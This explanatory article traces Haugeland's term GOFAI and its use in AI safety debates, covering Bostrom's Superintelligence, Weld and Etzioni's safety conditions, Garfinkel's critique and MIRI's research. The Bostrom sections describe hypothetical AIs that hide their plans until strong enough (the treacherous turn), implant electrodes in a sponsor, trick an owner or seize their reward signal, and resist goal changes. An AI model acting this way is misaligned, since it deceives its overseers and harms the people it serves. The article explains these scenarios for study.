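# GOFAI ("Good Old-Fashioned AI"): Haugeland's label for symbolic AI and its use in AI safety debates

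## What Haugeland meant by GOFAI

GOFAI, short for "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", is the American philosopher John Haugeland's name for the research programme that dominated artificial intelligence (AI) from the 1950s to the early 1980s. Its researchers held that intelligence is a matter of manipulating symbols by rules, much as a logician derives one line of a proof from the lines above it. Haugeland introduced the name in his book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), when a rival approach, neural networks, was coming back into favour. Nearly all of today's prominent AI systems descend from neural networks.

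The term has stayed in use longer than the research programme it named, and its meaning has drifted. In Haugeland's strict sense, GOFAI is the thesis that general intelligence is internal symbol manipulation. In the loose sense, it is any AI that isn't machine learning, whatever its makers think about minds. Writers on AI safety, who study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have used the term to contrast older ideas about dangerous machines with the systems that companies later built. How accurate that contrast is depends partly on which sense they mean.

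### Symbols, rules and networks

A symbol in a program is a discrete token, such as BOX, to which a programmer has assigned a meaning. A rule fixes which new tokens the program may write down, given the ones it already holds. Three lines are enough for an example:

1. LARGER(BOX, FOUNTAIN-PEN)
2. For any x and y: if LARGER(x, y), then NOT FITS-INSIDE(x, y)
3. NOT FITS-INSIDE(BOX, FOUNTAIN-PEN)

The programmer supplies line 1, a fact, and line 2, a rule. The program compares the "if" half of the rule with the fact and finds a match when x stands for BOX and y for FOUNTAIN-PEN. It then puts the same tokens into the "then" half and writes line 3. The procedure uses only the shapes of the tokens. If the programmer replaced BOX with T17 and LARGER with R4 throughout, the same steps would produce the same result in the new notation.

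This kind of AI is symbolic AI. *Why Did GOFAI become Gone AI?* (2025), a blog post by someone who did AI research in the 1980s, describes the working assumption then that researchers could build AI by putting knowledge into a formal language such as predicate calculus (the logic of the three lines above), applying inference rules to it, and adding heuristics, or rules of thumb, to keep the number of possible inferences from exploding.

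Companies took up the idea in expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules, collected from human specialists, to a narrow field. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, had several hundred rules about bacterial infections and was useless on any other subject. One rule was that if an organism takes the Gram stain, is round and grows in chains, then it is probably a streptococcus. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a much broader project, Cyc. He and his staff set out to write down common sense in millions of logical statements, such as "nobody can be in two places at once", so that a program could reason about whatever an ordinary person can.

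A neural network contains no statements of this sort. It consists of simple units, each of which receives numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from other units, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on an output:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here b is a constant and f is a fixed function, for example one that turns every negative total into zero. The weights are set by training rather than written by hand. Training starts from arbitrary values, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the network learns to handle the word "pen" correctly, its information about pens is spread across many weights, and no single weight means "pen". This approach is called connectionism, and deep learning is its modern form, with many layers of units. Neuro-symbolic AI combines the two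 traditions. For example, a trained network might turn a photograph into tokens such as BOX, and a logic program might then reason about them.

### The definition of 1985

On page 113 of his book, Haugeland listed two claims that he took to be essential to every GOFAI theory. The first is that people deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably, whether consciously or subconsciously. The second is that this capacity for reasonable thought amounts to "a faculty for internal 'automatic' symbol manipulation".

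Both are claims about human beings. Together they imply that people get jokes and find their way home by reasoning, whether or not they notice it, and that this reasoning is of the same general kind as the deduction about the box. Haugeland allowed that the inner symbols could form a system vastly different from any ordinary language, as long as it built complex expressions out of simple parts with arbitrary meanings. He also stressed that the thesis is a substantive claim about the world and could be false.

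Nine years earlier, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had stated a similar idea in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They had spent two decades writing programs that simulated human problem solving. They defined a physical symbol system as a set of physical patterns, called symbols, that are joined into larger expressions, together with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Their hypothesis was that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

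Newell and Simon claimed that being a physical symbol system is necessary for general intelligence, meaning that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be one. They also claimed that it is sufficient, meaning that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, with roughly the scope of human action.

Haugeland's claims imply that the right symbol manipulation is sufficient for intelligence. If human thought is symbol manipulation, and it makes no difference what material does the manipulating, then a machine that performed the right manipulations would be as intelligent as a person. His claims don't imply that symbol manipulation is necessary for intelligence, because that would cover every possible intelligent system, and Haugeland expressly declined to discuss the intellects of Martians or squids. A discovery that human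 brains don't run on symbols would refute both Haugeland's GOFAI and Newell and Simon's necessity claim, but a symbol-manipulating machine might still prove intelligent. A neural network with general intelligence would also count against necessity, unless somebody analysed it and found symbols inside.

Much of what people now call GOFAI falls outside Haugeland's definition. The perceptron, a simple neural network from the late 1950s, is old-fashioned, but its weights are not symbols. A program that only solves algebra problems manipulates symbols, but nobody presents it as a general intelligence. Haugeland excluded expert systems on page 5 of the book, as commercial ventures that "make no pretense of developing or applying psychological principles". Neuro-symbolic hybrids don't qualify because they add neural networks to the symbols, whereas the GOFAI thesis is that symbols are enough. Cyc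 is harder to classify. Lenat wanted to build general intelligence from hand-written symbols, which fits the description on page 113 very well, but he was building a machine and not a theory of how people think, which should rule it out by the reasoning on page 5.

### The box in the pen

Haugeland chose "old-fashioned" because symbolic AI was losing influence. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he told Costas Pagondiotis that symbol manipulation had been a paradigm in Thomas Kuhn's sense, a framework that a whole science shares, and had dominated AI, cognitive psychology and even linguistics for about 25 years. By the mid-1980s, many younger scientists were turning to connectionism.

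In the same interview he explained what had gone wrong. One difficulty was relevance, which he illustrated with a sentence that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had proposed in 1960 as a problem for translation programs: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or a child's enclosure, and most other languages have separate words for the two, so a translator has to choose. People choose the playpen at once, because a typical box would not fit inside a fountain pen.

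That is the conclusion of the three-line deduction above, so the logic is simple. The hard part is finding line 1. A program with common sense would store many facts about boxes, fountain pens and play pens, such as what they cost, who buys them and which of them leak. Nothing in the sentence indicates that size is the relevant fact. The program could try everything, but an answer usually requires several facts together, and the number of combinations grows very quickly, a problem called the combinatorial explosion. If the program stores 100 facts about each of the three objects, those 300 facts form 44,850 pairs, about 4.5 million triples and about 331 million sets of four.

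Context adds to the difficulty. Haugeland put another sentence in front: "They never found the microfilm. The box was in the pen." Now the box may be tiny, and the pen may be a fountain pen. The new sentence brings in more facts (200 of them would raise the number of triples to about 20.7 million) and overturns a conclusion that had looked safe. Ordinary deduction can't do this, because adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion that already followed from the others. The programmer would have to restrict line 1 to *typical* boxes and then list what makes a box atypical, and that list has no obvious end.

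Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990) that organizing facts better does not solve the problem. A system cannot sort facts only by the features of the things they describe, because relevance depends on the goal. Two armchairs of identical shape are equally good to sit in, but they may differ greatly for somebody who has to carry or pay for them.

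Haugeland judged that AI had struggled with relevance for at least a generation, with results that "were never better than dismal". He did not claim to have proved the problem insoluble. He concluded that the paradigm had been misguided because it had looked promising, then got stuck and collapsed. That history is decent evidence against the methods people tried on the computers they had, but weaker evidence against every symbolic system anyone might build. Language models now routinely resolve sentences like Bar-Hillel's, though nobody wrote down the sizes of pens for them, so machines can do the task. Their success doesn't show whether a system of hand-written symbols could have done it.

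He gave more weight to an objection about perception and skill. GOFAI grew out of symbol manipulation and so concentrated on language. Its researchers treated seeing and acting as mere input and output for the symbol system. Haugeland thought the real reason was that nobody had any serious idea how to build them. But people also read maps, operate machines and keep up intricate social practices. He held that language and these abilities depend on each other so thoroughly that neither could be what it is without the other. He told Pagondiotis that people master even a vocabulary as a skill, like knitting or riding a bicycle.

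Haugeland's examples establish that people have know-how they cannot write out as statements. It is less clear that a machine would need the same know-how to reason or be useful. Someone who wanted to build a capable machine, rather than copy a person, could accept all of these examples and continue the work.

### Quarrels over the label

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was a researcher of that kind. Haugeland named him, Alan Turing and Newell among the people whose work made the programme possible. McCarthy called the book excellent in a draft review, *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987), but said that Haugeland had "got the *Very Idea* wrong".

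McCarthy thought the main error was to treat AI as a branch of biology, concerned with how people think. He placed it in computer science, next to linear programming, the mathematics of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. In his view, AI studies how a machine should decide how to achieve goals with limited information and computing power, and it assumes only that computation can produce intelligent behaviour. He left the question of how far human thought is digital to psychologists and physiologists. He suggested that hormones might intervene in thought in some analogue way, and that this would not undermine AI.

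McCarthy also objected that Haugeland had left out expert systems, which McCarthy thought represented the current state of the science, and mathematical logic. He illustrated his argument for logic with a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written in the 1950s. It scored positions by a weighted sum of features, such as the number of kings, and adjusted the weights by replaying master games. But checkers books contain advice that doesn't fit into a weighted sum. For example, a king can pin two opposing men against the edge of the board. If this lasts until the other pieces have become kings, the side with the pin has one more piece on the rest of the board and can force a win. The benefit may be 30 moves away, too far for the program to look ahead. A programmer could add this one trick to the program, but McCarthy wanted a program that a person could tell about the trick without knowing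 its internal workings, since the alternative was "education by brain surgery". He favored logic because it lets a machine take in a fact before anyone knows how the fact will be used.

McCarthy's correction makes the label harder to use. His assumption that computation can produce intelligent behaviour does not separate GOFAI from its rivals, because a neural network may also be able to do this. Haugeland's thesis does separate them, but McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI, rejected it.

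The AI researcher Drew McDermott went further in *GOFAI Considered Harmful (And Mythical)* (2015), where he found Haugeland's description incoherent and called GOFAI a myth. McCarthy's review gives that charge some support, as does Minsky's view by 1990 that purely symbolic systems were inherently bad at the approximate, analogical connections on which common sense relies. Minsky wanted researchers to combine them with networks. But Newell and Simon had defended an even stronger thesis than Haugeland's to their whole profession. Some researchers therefore did believe the thesis, and the myth is that everyone who wrote symbolic programs did.

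Other authors used the term differently. In *GOFAI* (2014), a chapter of a handbook on AI, Margaret Boden uses it to mean classical, symbolic AI, whether the aim is to build a useful system or to develop a theory of the mind. Expert systems are GOFAI in this sense, but Haugeland did not count them as GOFAI. Boden warned only against using "AI" to mean GOFAI alone.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig read the term more narrowly. In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in the second edition of their standard textbook (2003), they take GOFAI to be the claim that a system reasoning logically from facts and rules can capture all intelligent behaviour, and they match it with the simplest logical agent in the book. Such an agent runs into the qualification problem, which is that no set of logical rules captures everything, as the microfilm illustrates. They concede this to the philosopher Hubert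 Dreyfus, the best-known critic of early AI, but reply that probabilistic reasoning suits open-ended domains better. In their view, Dreyfus had therefore refuted one way of programming computers, and they joke that his book *What Computers Can't Do* would have made less of a stir if the title had mentioned only logical, rule-based programs that do not learn. Their reply is a good answer to a complaint about rigid rules, but it doesn't solve Haugeland's relevance problem, because a program that attaches probabilities to hand-made symbols still has to find the symbols that matter.

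### How the word loosened

In everyday technical talk, GOFAI now means almost anything that doesn't use machine learning. One contributor to an online discussion of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who rejected GOFAI, applied the term to minimax search and Monte Carlo tree search, but admitted that this might be a misuse. In a game program, minimax looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and picks the move whose worst outcome is best. Monte Carlo tree search samples many possible continuations and concentrates on moves that have done well so far. Both fit the loose sense of GOFAI because a programmer can write them out in full with no learned weights, but they don't fit the strict sense because a method for choosing moves is not a theory of general intelligence.

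One online encyclopedia lists AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as an example of GOFAI, which is a stranger choice. McCarthy had noted in 1987 that there were no good Go programs. Go requires a player to break the board into separate situations, analyse each and work out how they interact, and nobody knew how to make a program do that. DeepMind's researchers trained neural networks to propose moves and estimate who was winning, and used both in a Monte Carlo tree search, rather than writing such an analysis themselves.

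AlphaGo is not GOFAI by the 1985 definition, and since it learned from data, it isn't GOFAI in the loose sense either. Its search and the rules of Go are explicit, so part of it looks like symbolic AI. Even that part does not fit Haugeland's definition, because he held that chess is not an interpreted system. Chess pieces do not stand for anything outside the game, and neither do the stones in Go. AlphaGo identifies promising moves using learned weights to which nobody assigned a meaning. It also plays only Go, and its makers did not present it as an account of human thought. It is much closer to Samuel's checkers program, which also used lookahead and adjustable weights.

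In the encyclopedia's description of current usage, GOFAI means explicit instructions for a single task, as opposed to machine learning. This definition excludes AlphaGo as well. It also nearly reverses the original meaning, since Haugeland coined the term for the approach of people who expected symbols to give a machine the general, flexible intelligence of an ordinary person.

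## GOFAI in Bostrom's "Superintelligence" and safety by written rules

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that machines may far surpass human intelligence and that people could then lose control of them. Much of the book is about how to give such a machine acceptable goals. The opening chapter describes GOFAI as a phase of AI research that had ended. It is less clear whether Bostrom's safety arguments also abandoned symbolic AI.

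### The term in chapter 1

Bostrom introduces GOFAI as another name for the "traditional logicist paradigm", which focused on high-level symbol manipulation and peaked with the expert systems of the 1980s. Since he includes expert systems, he uses the term roughly as Boden does and not in Haugeland's strict sense. He also applies it to early translation programs, for which linguists had to write a grammar of each language from scratch.

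Bostrom describes several weaknesses of the older programs. Many relied on something close to exhaustive search, which led to a combinatorial explosion. With five axioms and one inference rule, for example, a program can find a five-line proof by checking 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, but a 50-line proof would take about 8.9 × 10³⁴. Developers later built hundreds of expert systems, but the small ones were of little use and the large ones were expensive to build, test and keep up to date. GOFAI programs were also brittle, and typically produced "complete nonsense" if the programmers made a single slightly wrong assumption.

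Neural networks and genetic algorithms became popular in the 1990s because they seemed able to overcome some of these problems. Minor damage to a neural network usually makes it perform slightly worse rather than fail completely, a property called graceful degradation. Bostrom thought it more important that networks learn from examples. After training on sonar signals, a network could tell submarines, mines and sea life apart more accurately than human experts, and nobody had to define the categories or weigh the features in advance. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, mutates and recombines them at random, and retains those that score best on a fitness function. Over thousands of generations, it can produce efficient designs unlike anything an engineer would draw. Bostrom warned that this works only if the programmer finds a good way to encode the candidates, and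 that even then the combinatorial explosion often makes it fail.

He did not treat neural networks as the final answer. In his account, all these methods are shortcuts towards an ideal agent that assigns a probability to every possible world, revises the probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of action a = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

The sum runs over all possible worlds w. P(w | a) is the probability of world w if the agent takes action a, and the utility function U assigns each world a number for how desirable it is. No computer could carry out this calculation in full. A screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, which is more than the number of computations Bostrom expected ever to take place in the observable universe.

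The formula applies to both GOFAI and its rivals, since the probabilities could come from hand-written facts or from trained weights. Bostrom used the same ideal agent in his chapters on safety, so his picture of a dangerous machine comes more from decision theory than from symbolic AI. Any link to GOFAI would lie in how the agent gets U.

### Goals written in code

The most obvious way to give an AI rules or goals is for a programmer to write them, which Bostrom calls direct specification. *Superintelligence 14*, part of an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, describes two forms of it. Programmers can write rules for the AI to obey, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, or they can write down an outcome for it to promote.

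Bostrom explains the difficulty with the example of happiness. The programmer needs a utility function that assigns higher numbers to worlds with more happiness. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer must define it. A definition in terms of enjoyment or human potential only postpones the work, because those words need definitions too. The definition must eventually "bottom out" in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

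This resembles Haugeland's complaint about common sense. People can recognise happiness without being able to write down how, just as they can recognise which pen a box would fit into. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) reviewed the book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* and was reminded of the 1960s arguments that a machine could never be intelligent because it could only manipulate registers. Bostrom had compared the task with computer vision to show how hard it was, but Davis pointed out that Bostrom was assuming researchers would solve computer vision anyway. Davis added that a superintelligence that could manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, and he did not see why it would then be technically difficult to make it follow that morality. He proposed choosing some admirable people, all of them dead so that the AI could not tamper with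 their opinions, and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

Davis was right that a machine can acquire the concept of happiness without a programmer's definition. Language models have done so from text, and Matthew Barnett later built an argument about human values on that fact. But Bostrom did not doubt that a superintelligence would understand people. He feared what he called perverse instantiation, in which an AI fulfils its goal in a way that its makers did not foresee and would not want. Bostrom gives the example of an AI with the goal "make the project's sponsor happy":

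1. At first the AI can please the sponsor only in roughly the intended way. It answers questions helpfully, has a delightful personality and makes money.
2. As it becomes more capable, it does all this better, and everything seems to be going well.
3. It then works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and more reliably.
4. If nobody can stop it by then, it implants them. If somebody still can, it may conceal the idea and go on being delightful until it is strong enough.

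Bostrom calls the change in behaviour a treacherous turn. At step 3 the AI may know that the sponsor would object. According to *Superintelligence 12*, from the same reading group, Bostrom answers that the AI knows what the programmers meant, but its goal is what they wrote. Davis's instruction has the same problem. If the AI does whatever people tell it in English, in the sense they intend, somebody has already given it the right goal, and Davis does not explain how.

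Only the goal in this example has to be written by hand. Step 3 requires an AI that is good at finding new methods, which could be a trained neural network. Programmers can also write a formula for rewarding a neural network during training, and that formula may have the same gaps as a definition of happiness. Direct specification is a GOFAI-like way of setting goals, but the AI that is given them doesn't have to be symbolic.

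### Written rules in a symbolic planner

Twenty years earlier, Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) had worked out written safety rules for a fully symbolic machine. Its title comes from Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The paper's own examples involve smaller harms. In one, a user tells a software agent to reduce disk use below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

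Weld and Etzioni's agent was a classical planner, a program that stores a list of statements about the world and a description of what each action changes, then searches for a sequence of actions that makes the user's goal true. They added two kinds of condition. The agent must never make a *dont-disturb* condition false, even if this means disobeying an order. It may make a *restore* condition false temporarily, but must make it true again by the end unless the order itself rules this out. For example, an agent with a *restore* condition on compressed files could uncompress old mail to search it, but would then compress it again.

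The condition that protects the documents is:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The sign ∨ means "or", and f stands for any file. Every file that exists when the agent receives its order must either remain a file or have a copy on tape. The agent is responsible only for what it changes, so if a condition is already false of some file at the start, the agent does not have to make it true.

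Suppose the planner considers the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes a document. Its description of the command includes the effect ¬isa(paper.tex, file), meaning that paper.tex is no longer a file. The planner compares this with the condition and finds that the command would violate it if paper.tex is not on tape. It then has four possible repairs:

| Repair | When the planner can use it | Result for paper.tex |
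|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Fails, because paper.tex exists |
| Confront | The effect occurs only in certain circumstances, which the planner can prevent | Fails, because the command always deletes |
| Evade | The planner can make the rest of the condition true | Works, if the agent copies paper.tex to tape |
| Refuse | Always | The planner drops the command and looks for another way to free space |

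So the agent either archives the document before deleting it or leaves it alone. The time this test takes grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the number of terms in the condition. Weld and Etzioni preferred such conditions to a utility function partly because they require less computation. An agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan, whereas theirs accepts any plan that reaches the goal within the rules.

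The guarantee holds only if the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, nobody else changes anything, and every action has predictable effects, all of which the programmers have listed. Weld and Etzioni regarded the assumptions of a static world and complete information as the most important ones to weaken. The protection also depends on how the condition is worded. A command that emptied paper.tex but left the file in place would satisfy the condition, because an empty file is still a file. That would be a small-scale example of perverse instantiation, and the programmer would have to write another condition to prevent it.

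This test needs a list of the command's effects in the terms of the safety rule, and a neural network that operates a computer does not produce one. It uses its weights to turn its input into a command. Engineers could put a separate checker between the network and the computer, but they would have to write the descriptions of the effects themselves and keep them accurate while other people and programs changed the same files.

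### Goals that a machine learns

Bostrom did not expect direct specification to succeed, and he devoted much of a later chapter to alternatives. *Superintelligence 20* lists several. Designers could breed digital agents and select those with good values, or build a machine that forms new values from experience, as people seem to. They could also give a machine temporary goals and replace them once it has concepts sophisticated enough to represent human values, which Bostrom calls motivational scaffolding.

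Another option is reinforcement learning, in which a machine receives a reward signal and learns to behave in ways that increase it. Designers would reward it for acting on human values and hope that it adopted them. Bostrom considered this dangerous because a capable machine might seize control of the signal. This is another case of perverse instantiation, but it requires neither a written definition of happiness nor a machine that uses symbols, so the problem also affects trained systems.

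He was more hopeful about value learning. A value learner does not know its own utility function and assigns probabilities to many candidates:

expected value of action a = Σ P(w | a) × Σ P(U | w) × U(w)

The inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions, each weighted by how likely it is to be the correct one in world w. *Superintelligence 21* illustrates the difference with an owner who calls some of the machine's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to care about hearing the word, and would then gain by tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence that the action was good. Suppose it thinks an action has a 50% chance of being good, and that the owner says "friendly" after 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones. Hearing the word raises the probability that the action was good to 90%. If the machine has tricked the owner into saying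 "friendly" every time, the word is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 50%.

This removes the incentive to cheat only if the designers have built the machine to treat the word as evidence about something else and have defined, at least implicitly, what that something is. Bostrom discusses a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that defines it as whatever a simulated person would report as his values if he had enormous computing power to think with. The machine would work out the content, but people would still have to specify the target precisely. In this respect Bostrom's thinking about goals stayed closer to the symbolic tradition than his first chapter suggests.

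### Garfinkel's criticism

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, first came to the field through *Superintelligence*. In a later interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said the book barely discussed machine learning. He recalled that Bostrom's discussion of how to give an AI values spent about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, by then the main technique for building advanced agents. He also thought the classic arguments gave a misleading picture of how AI develops.

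Garfinkel called part of that picture the "brain in a box". In this scenario, for years there are only narrow programs with little effect on the world, and then, within a day or a month, somebody has a single system about as smart as a person. He instead expected AI to take over tasks gradually and become more general along the way, so people would see safety problems in minor forms before they became catastrophic.

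Bostrom's account of the treacherous turn contains a reply. It begins with gradual progress, as AI comes to run cars and military robots. There are accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing and a drone firing at civilians, but better systems have fewer of them, so the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. That conclusion fails once an AI is smart enough to behave well for strategic reasons. People may receive plenty of warnings and learn the wrong lesson from them. But the story still ends with one group of researchers letting one AI out of its test environment, so Bostrom does not abandon the brain in the box altogether.

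Garfinkel also argued that, in practice, developers give a system its goals and its abilities through the same process. He rejected the idea that AI becomes more capable on its own schedule while safety researchers race to find the right goals before a deadline. He imagined training a robot to clean a house with a hand-written reward for removing dust. It would throw out dusty valuables and rip open cushions for the dust inside, and nobody would want to use it. Developers would need better ways of conveying what people want before they had a useful product, so the deployment of capable systems would have to wait for progress on goals.

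Garfinkel himself gave the best answer when he said that this entanglement "doesn't resolve the issue". The faults of a city plan are harder to notice than ruined cushions. Training methods might become good enough that an AI city planner looks competent and people rely on it, even though its goals are still subtly wrong. He called this an "unhappy valley". The danger is close to the one Bostrom described, but it doesn't require a hand-written goal or a sudden leap in intelligence.

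### Goals fixed from the start

A related objection is that Bostrom's AI has a fixed set of goals from the moment its programmers switch it on, whereas a neural network starts with arbitrary weights and no real goals. Any goals it acquires form during training, while its developers can still test and correct it. If Bostrom assumed otherwise, he ruled out the most promising remedy, which is to correct the AI during training.

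The objection fits the story of the sponsor, but motivational scaffolding and value learning both let an AI's goals, or its beliefs about them, change after it starts running. Bostrom was concerned about timing, because an AI may be unable to represent any human value while it is unintelligent and may resist attempts to change its goals once it is superintelligent. *Superintelligence 20* explains that designers cannot leave the AI switched off until it understands enough, because it has to interact with the world to gain that understanding.

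The outcome then depends on whether an AI goes through a period in which it understands human values and still accepts correction. Language models are evidence that such a period exists, since they understand concepts such as happiness well and their developers can still retrain them. Training may still fail to attach a model's goals to the concept its developers had in mind. The length of the period may depend on how closely AI resembles the ideal agent with its single utility function. Bostrom noted that people do not try to switch off the process that changes their values, partly because they are not well described as maximising utility. One participant in the reading group asked why an AI should fit that description any better. If trained systems are like people in this respect, developers may have more time to correct them than Bostrom feared.

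## Did early MIRI assume symbolic AI?

Critics have made a similar complaint about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They say that MIRI developed its ideas about dangerous AI with symbolic programs in mind and kept them after neural networks had become the dominant approach. The complaint combines three claims: that MIRI expected general AI to be GOFAI, that it expected people to build general AI from parts they understood, and that its arguments about risk depend on one of these expectations. MIRI's writings contradict the first claim and largely support the second, but the third is harder to judge.

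### Against both schools

In *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, written two years before MIRI existed, Yudkowsky (1998) called both classical (symbolic) AI and connectionism "flat wrong". Connectionists held that nobody can program intelligence explicitly, but Yudkowsky thought people would have to program thought by hand, with a lot of hard work. He cited as a model Douglas Hofstadter's Copycat, a program that solves analogies (if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?) by breaking them into small elements such as bonds and groups. He planned an AI that would use classical AI only for jobs like arithmetic and chess, much as a person uses a pocket calculator.

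So he rejected GOFAI in Haugeland's sense, though a hand-programmed mind would still count as GOFAI in the loose sense, which covers everything except machine learning.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind all of intelligence. He thought intelligence required many specialised parts that depend on each other, and he arranged them in five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He saw search trees, neural networks and genetic algorithms as standalone tools that might help to get such a system started, but he called semantic networks, diagrams in which labelled links connect labelled concepts (BOX *is a* CONTAINER), "poisonous to AI research". He also criticised the first AI researchers for assuming that a mind could do without senses, a complaint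 Haugeland also made.

By 2008 Yudkowsky was using the phrase "suggestively named LISP tokens" for what he disliked in symbolic AI. LISP is the programming language in which researchers wrote many symbolic programs. A program that stores HUMAN(SOCRATES) seems to contain knowledge about people because the reader knows what the word means, but the program would work the same way with any other token. Yudkowsky believed that GOFAI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon.

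Yudkowsky did not infer this from the failure of earlier symbolic programs, since even thousands of failures don't show what would work. Promoters of neural networks had argued that logic had failed and that networks must therefore be the answer, as if there were no other possibility. Yudkowsky mocked them for still marketing an old idea as a revolution, although he thought that networks involved deeper mathematics than syllogisms and were even easier to analyse. The same year, he gave the example of someone naively expecting a neural network trained on winning and losing chess games to produce winning moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero later reached a superhuman level by training a network on games against itself and using tree search. Yudkowsky had underestimated neural networks, but that does not mean he believed in symbolic AI.

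Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, later said that before the rise of deep learning Yudkowsky had expected approaches that were neither GOFAI nor connectionist to reach milestones such as mastering Go. Bensinger's recollection is weaker evidence than what Yudkowsky wrote at the time, but the two agree. The best-known testimony to the contrary came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who recalled a Facebook exchange from the mid-2010s in which Yudkowsky had favoured symbolic AI over deep learning. In January 2026 the commenter looked up the exchange, admitted to having misremembered important details and told readers to treat the recollection as unreliable.

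### Parts that people understand

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), MIRI expected that any highly reliable AI would need at least some components that people had built from the ground up for safety and transparency. But it thought it quite plausible that humans would not design the software of the first superintelligent systems, and it claimed that its research would be useful regardless of their architecture.

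MIRI's case for transparency began with the limits of testing. In 2002, the researchers Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution did not use the capacitors an engineer would have used, but turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit would have failed in a room without that computer, and tests on a simulated board would not have exposed the weakness unless somebody had thought to simulate radio signals. A search process smarter than its designers could find many more such solutions, so MIRI wanted people to understand how the process worked before they ran it.

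To find out what was missing, MIRI's researchers looked for problems they could not solve even with unlimited computing power. One was to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. The known brute-force method treats every possible program, up to some length, as a model of the world. It discards the models that contradict its observations and takes the actions that the rest predict will earn the highest score. This works if the world supplies a score, as a game does, because the method only needs each model's predictions, not its inner workings. To make diamond, the computer would have to find the carbon atoms in a model and count the bonds between them. Nobody knew how to write a program that could do this and still recognise carbon atoms after replacing its theory of atoms with quantum mechanics.

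In the comments on MIRI's post, a reader, Jacob Cannell, objected that machine learning was a field of approximations, like computer graphics, in which people test what works and rarely prove anything. Nate Soares, who led MIRI, replied that the makers of expert systems could have defended their ad hoc rules the same way before Judea Pearl and others developed a proper theory of probabilistic reasoning. Cannell answered that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, while neural networks were replacing them almost everywhere.

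Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to be able to explain the algorithm. He wondered whether Cannell instead expected the programmer to say it was just a big neural net that somebody had trained for a long time. A developer of today's language models would have to give more or less that answer.

### The Löbian obstacle

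MIRI's mathematical work on self-modifying AI looks more like GOFAI. Suppose an AI builds an improved version of itself, which builds another, and so on. *Tiling agents*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, asks how the original AI can trust its descendants to keep its goals. Even small risks add up, since if each new version had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, the goals would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million versions.

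*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that take an action only after proving it safe in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules that includes arithmetic. One such agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs.

1. The agent cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it cannot predict what a smarter agent will do. It needs a general proof that whatever the successor does will be safe.
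2. It can prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves "this action is safe".
3. To conclude that the action really is safe, it needs another premise: if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
4. This sounds harmless, since the agent already relies on T. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T also proves P itself.
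5. The agent can therefore establish the premise only for actions that T proves safe anyway. It would have to find those proofs itself, one action at a time, which step 1 ruled out.

In symbols, with □P for "T proves P", Löb's theorem is:

if T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P

If T could prove that every statement it proves is true, it could prove □P → P where P is "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove that every statement it proves is true.

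The agent can get round this by giving its successor a weaker theory, whose reliability the agent can prove from its own theory. The successor must then give its own successor a still weaker theory. An agent that starts ten levels above the weakest theory can have ten generations of descendants, but the last can't approve a successor this way. The obstacle arises from requiring a proof of safety for every modification, a rule that some critics have suggested.

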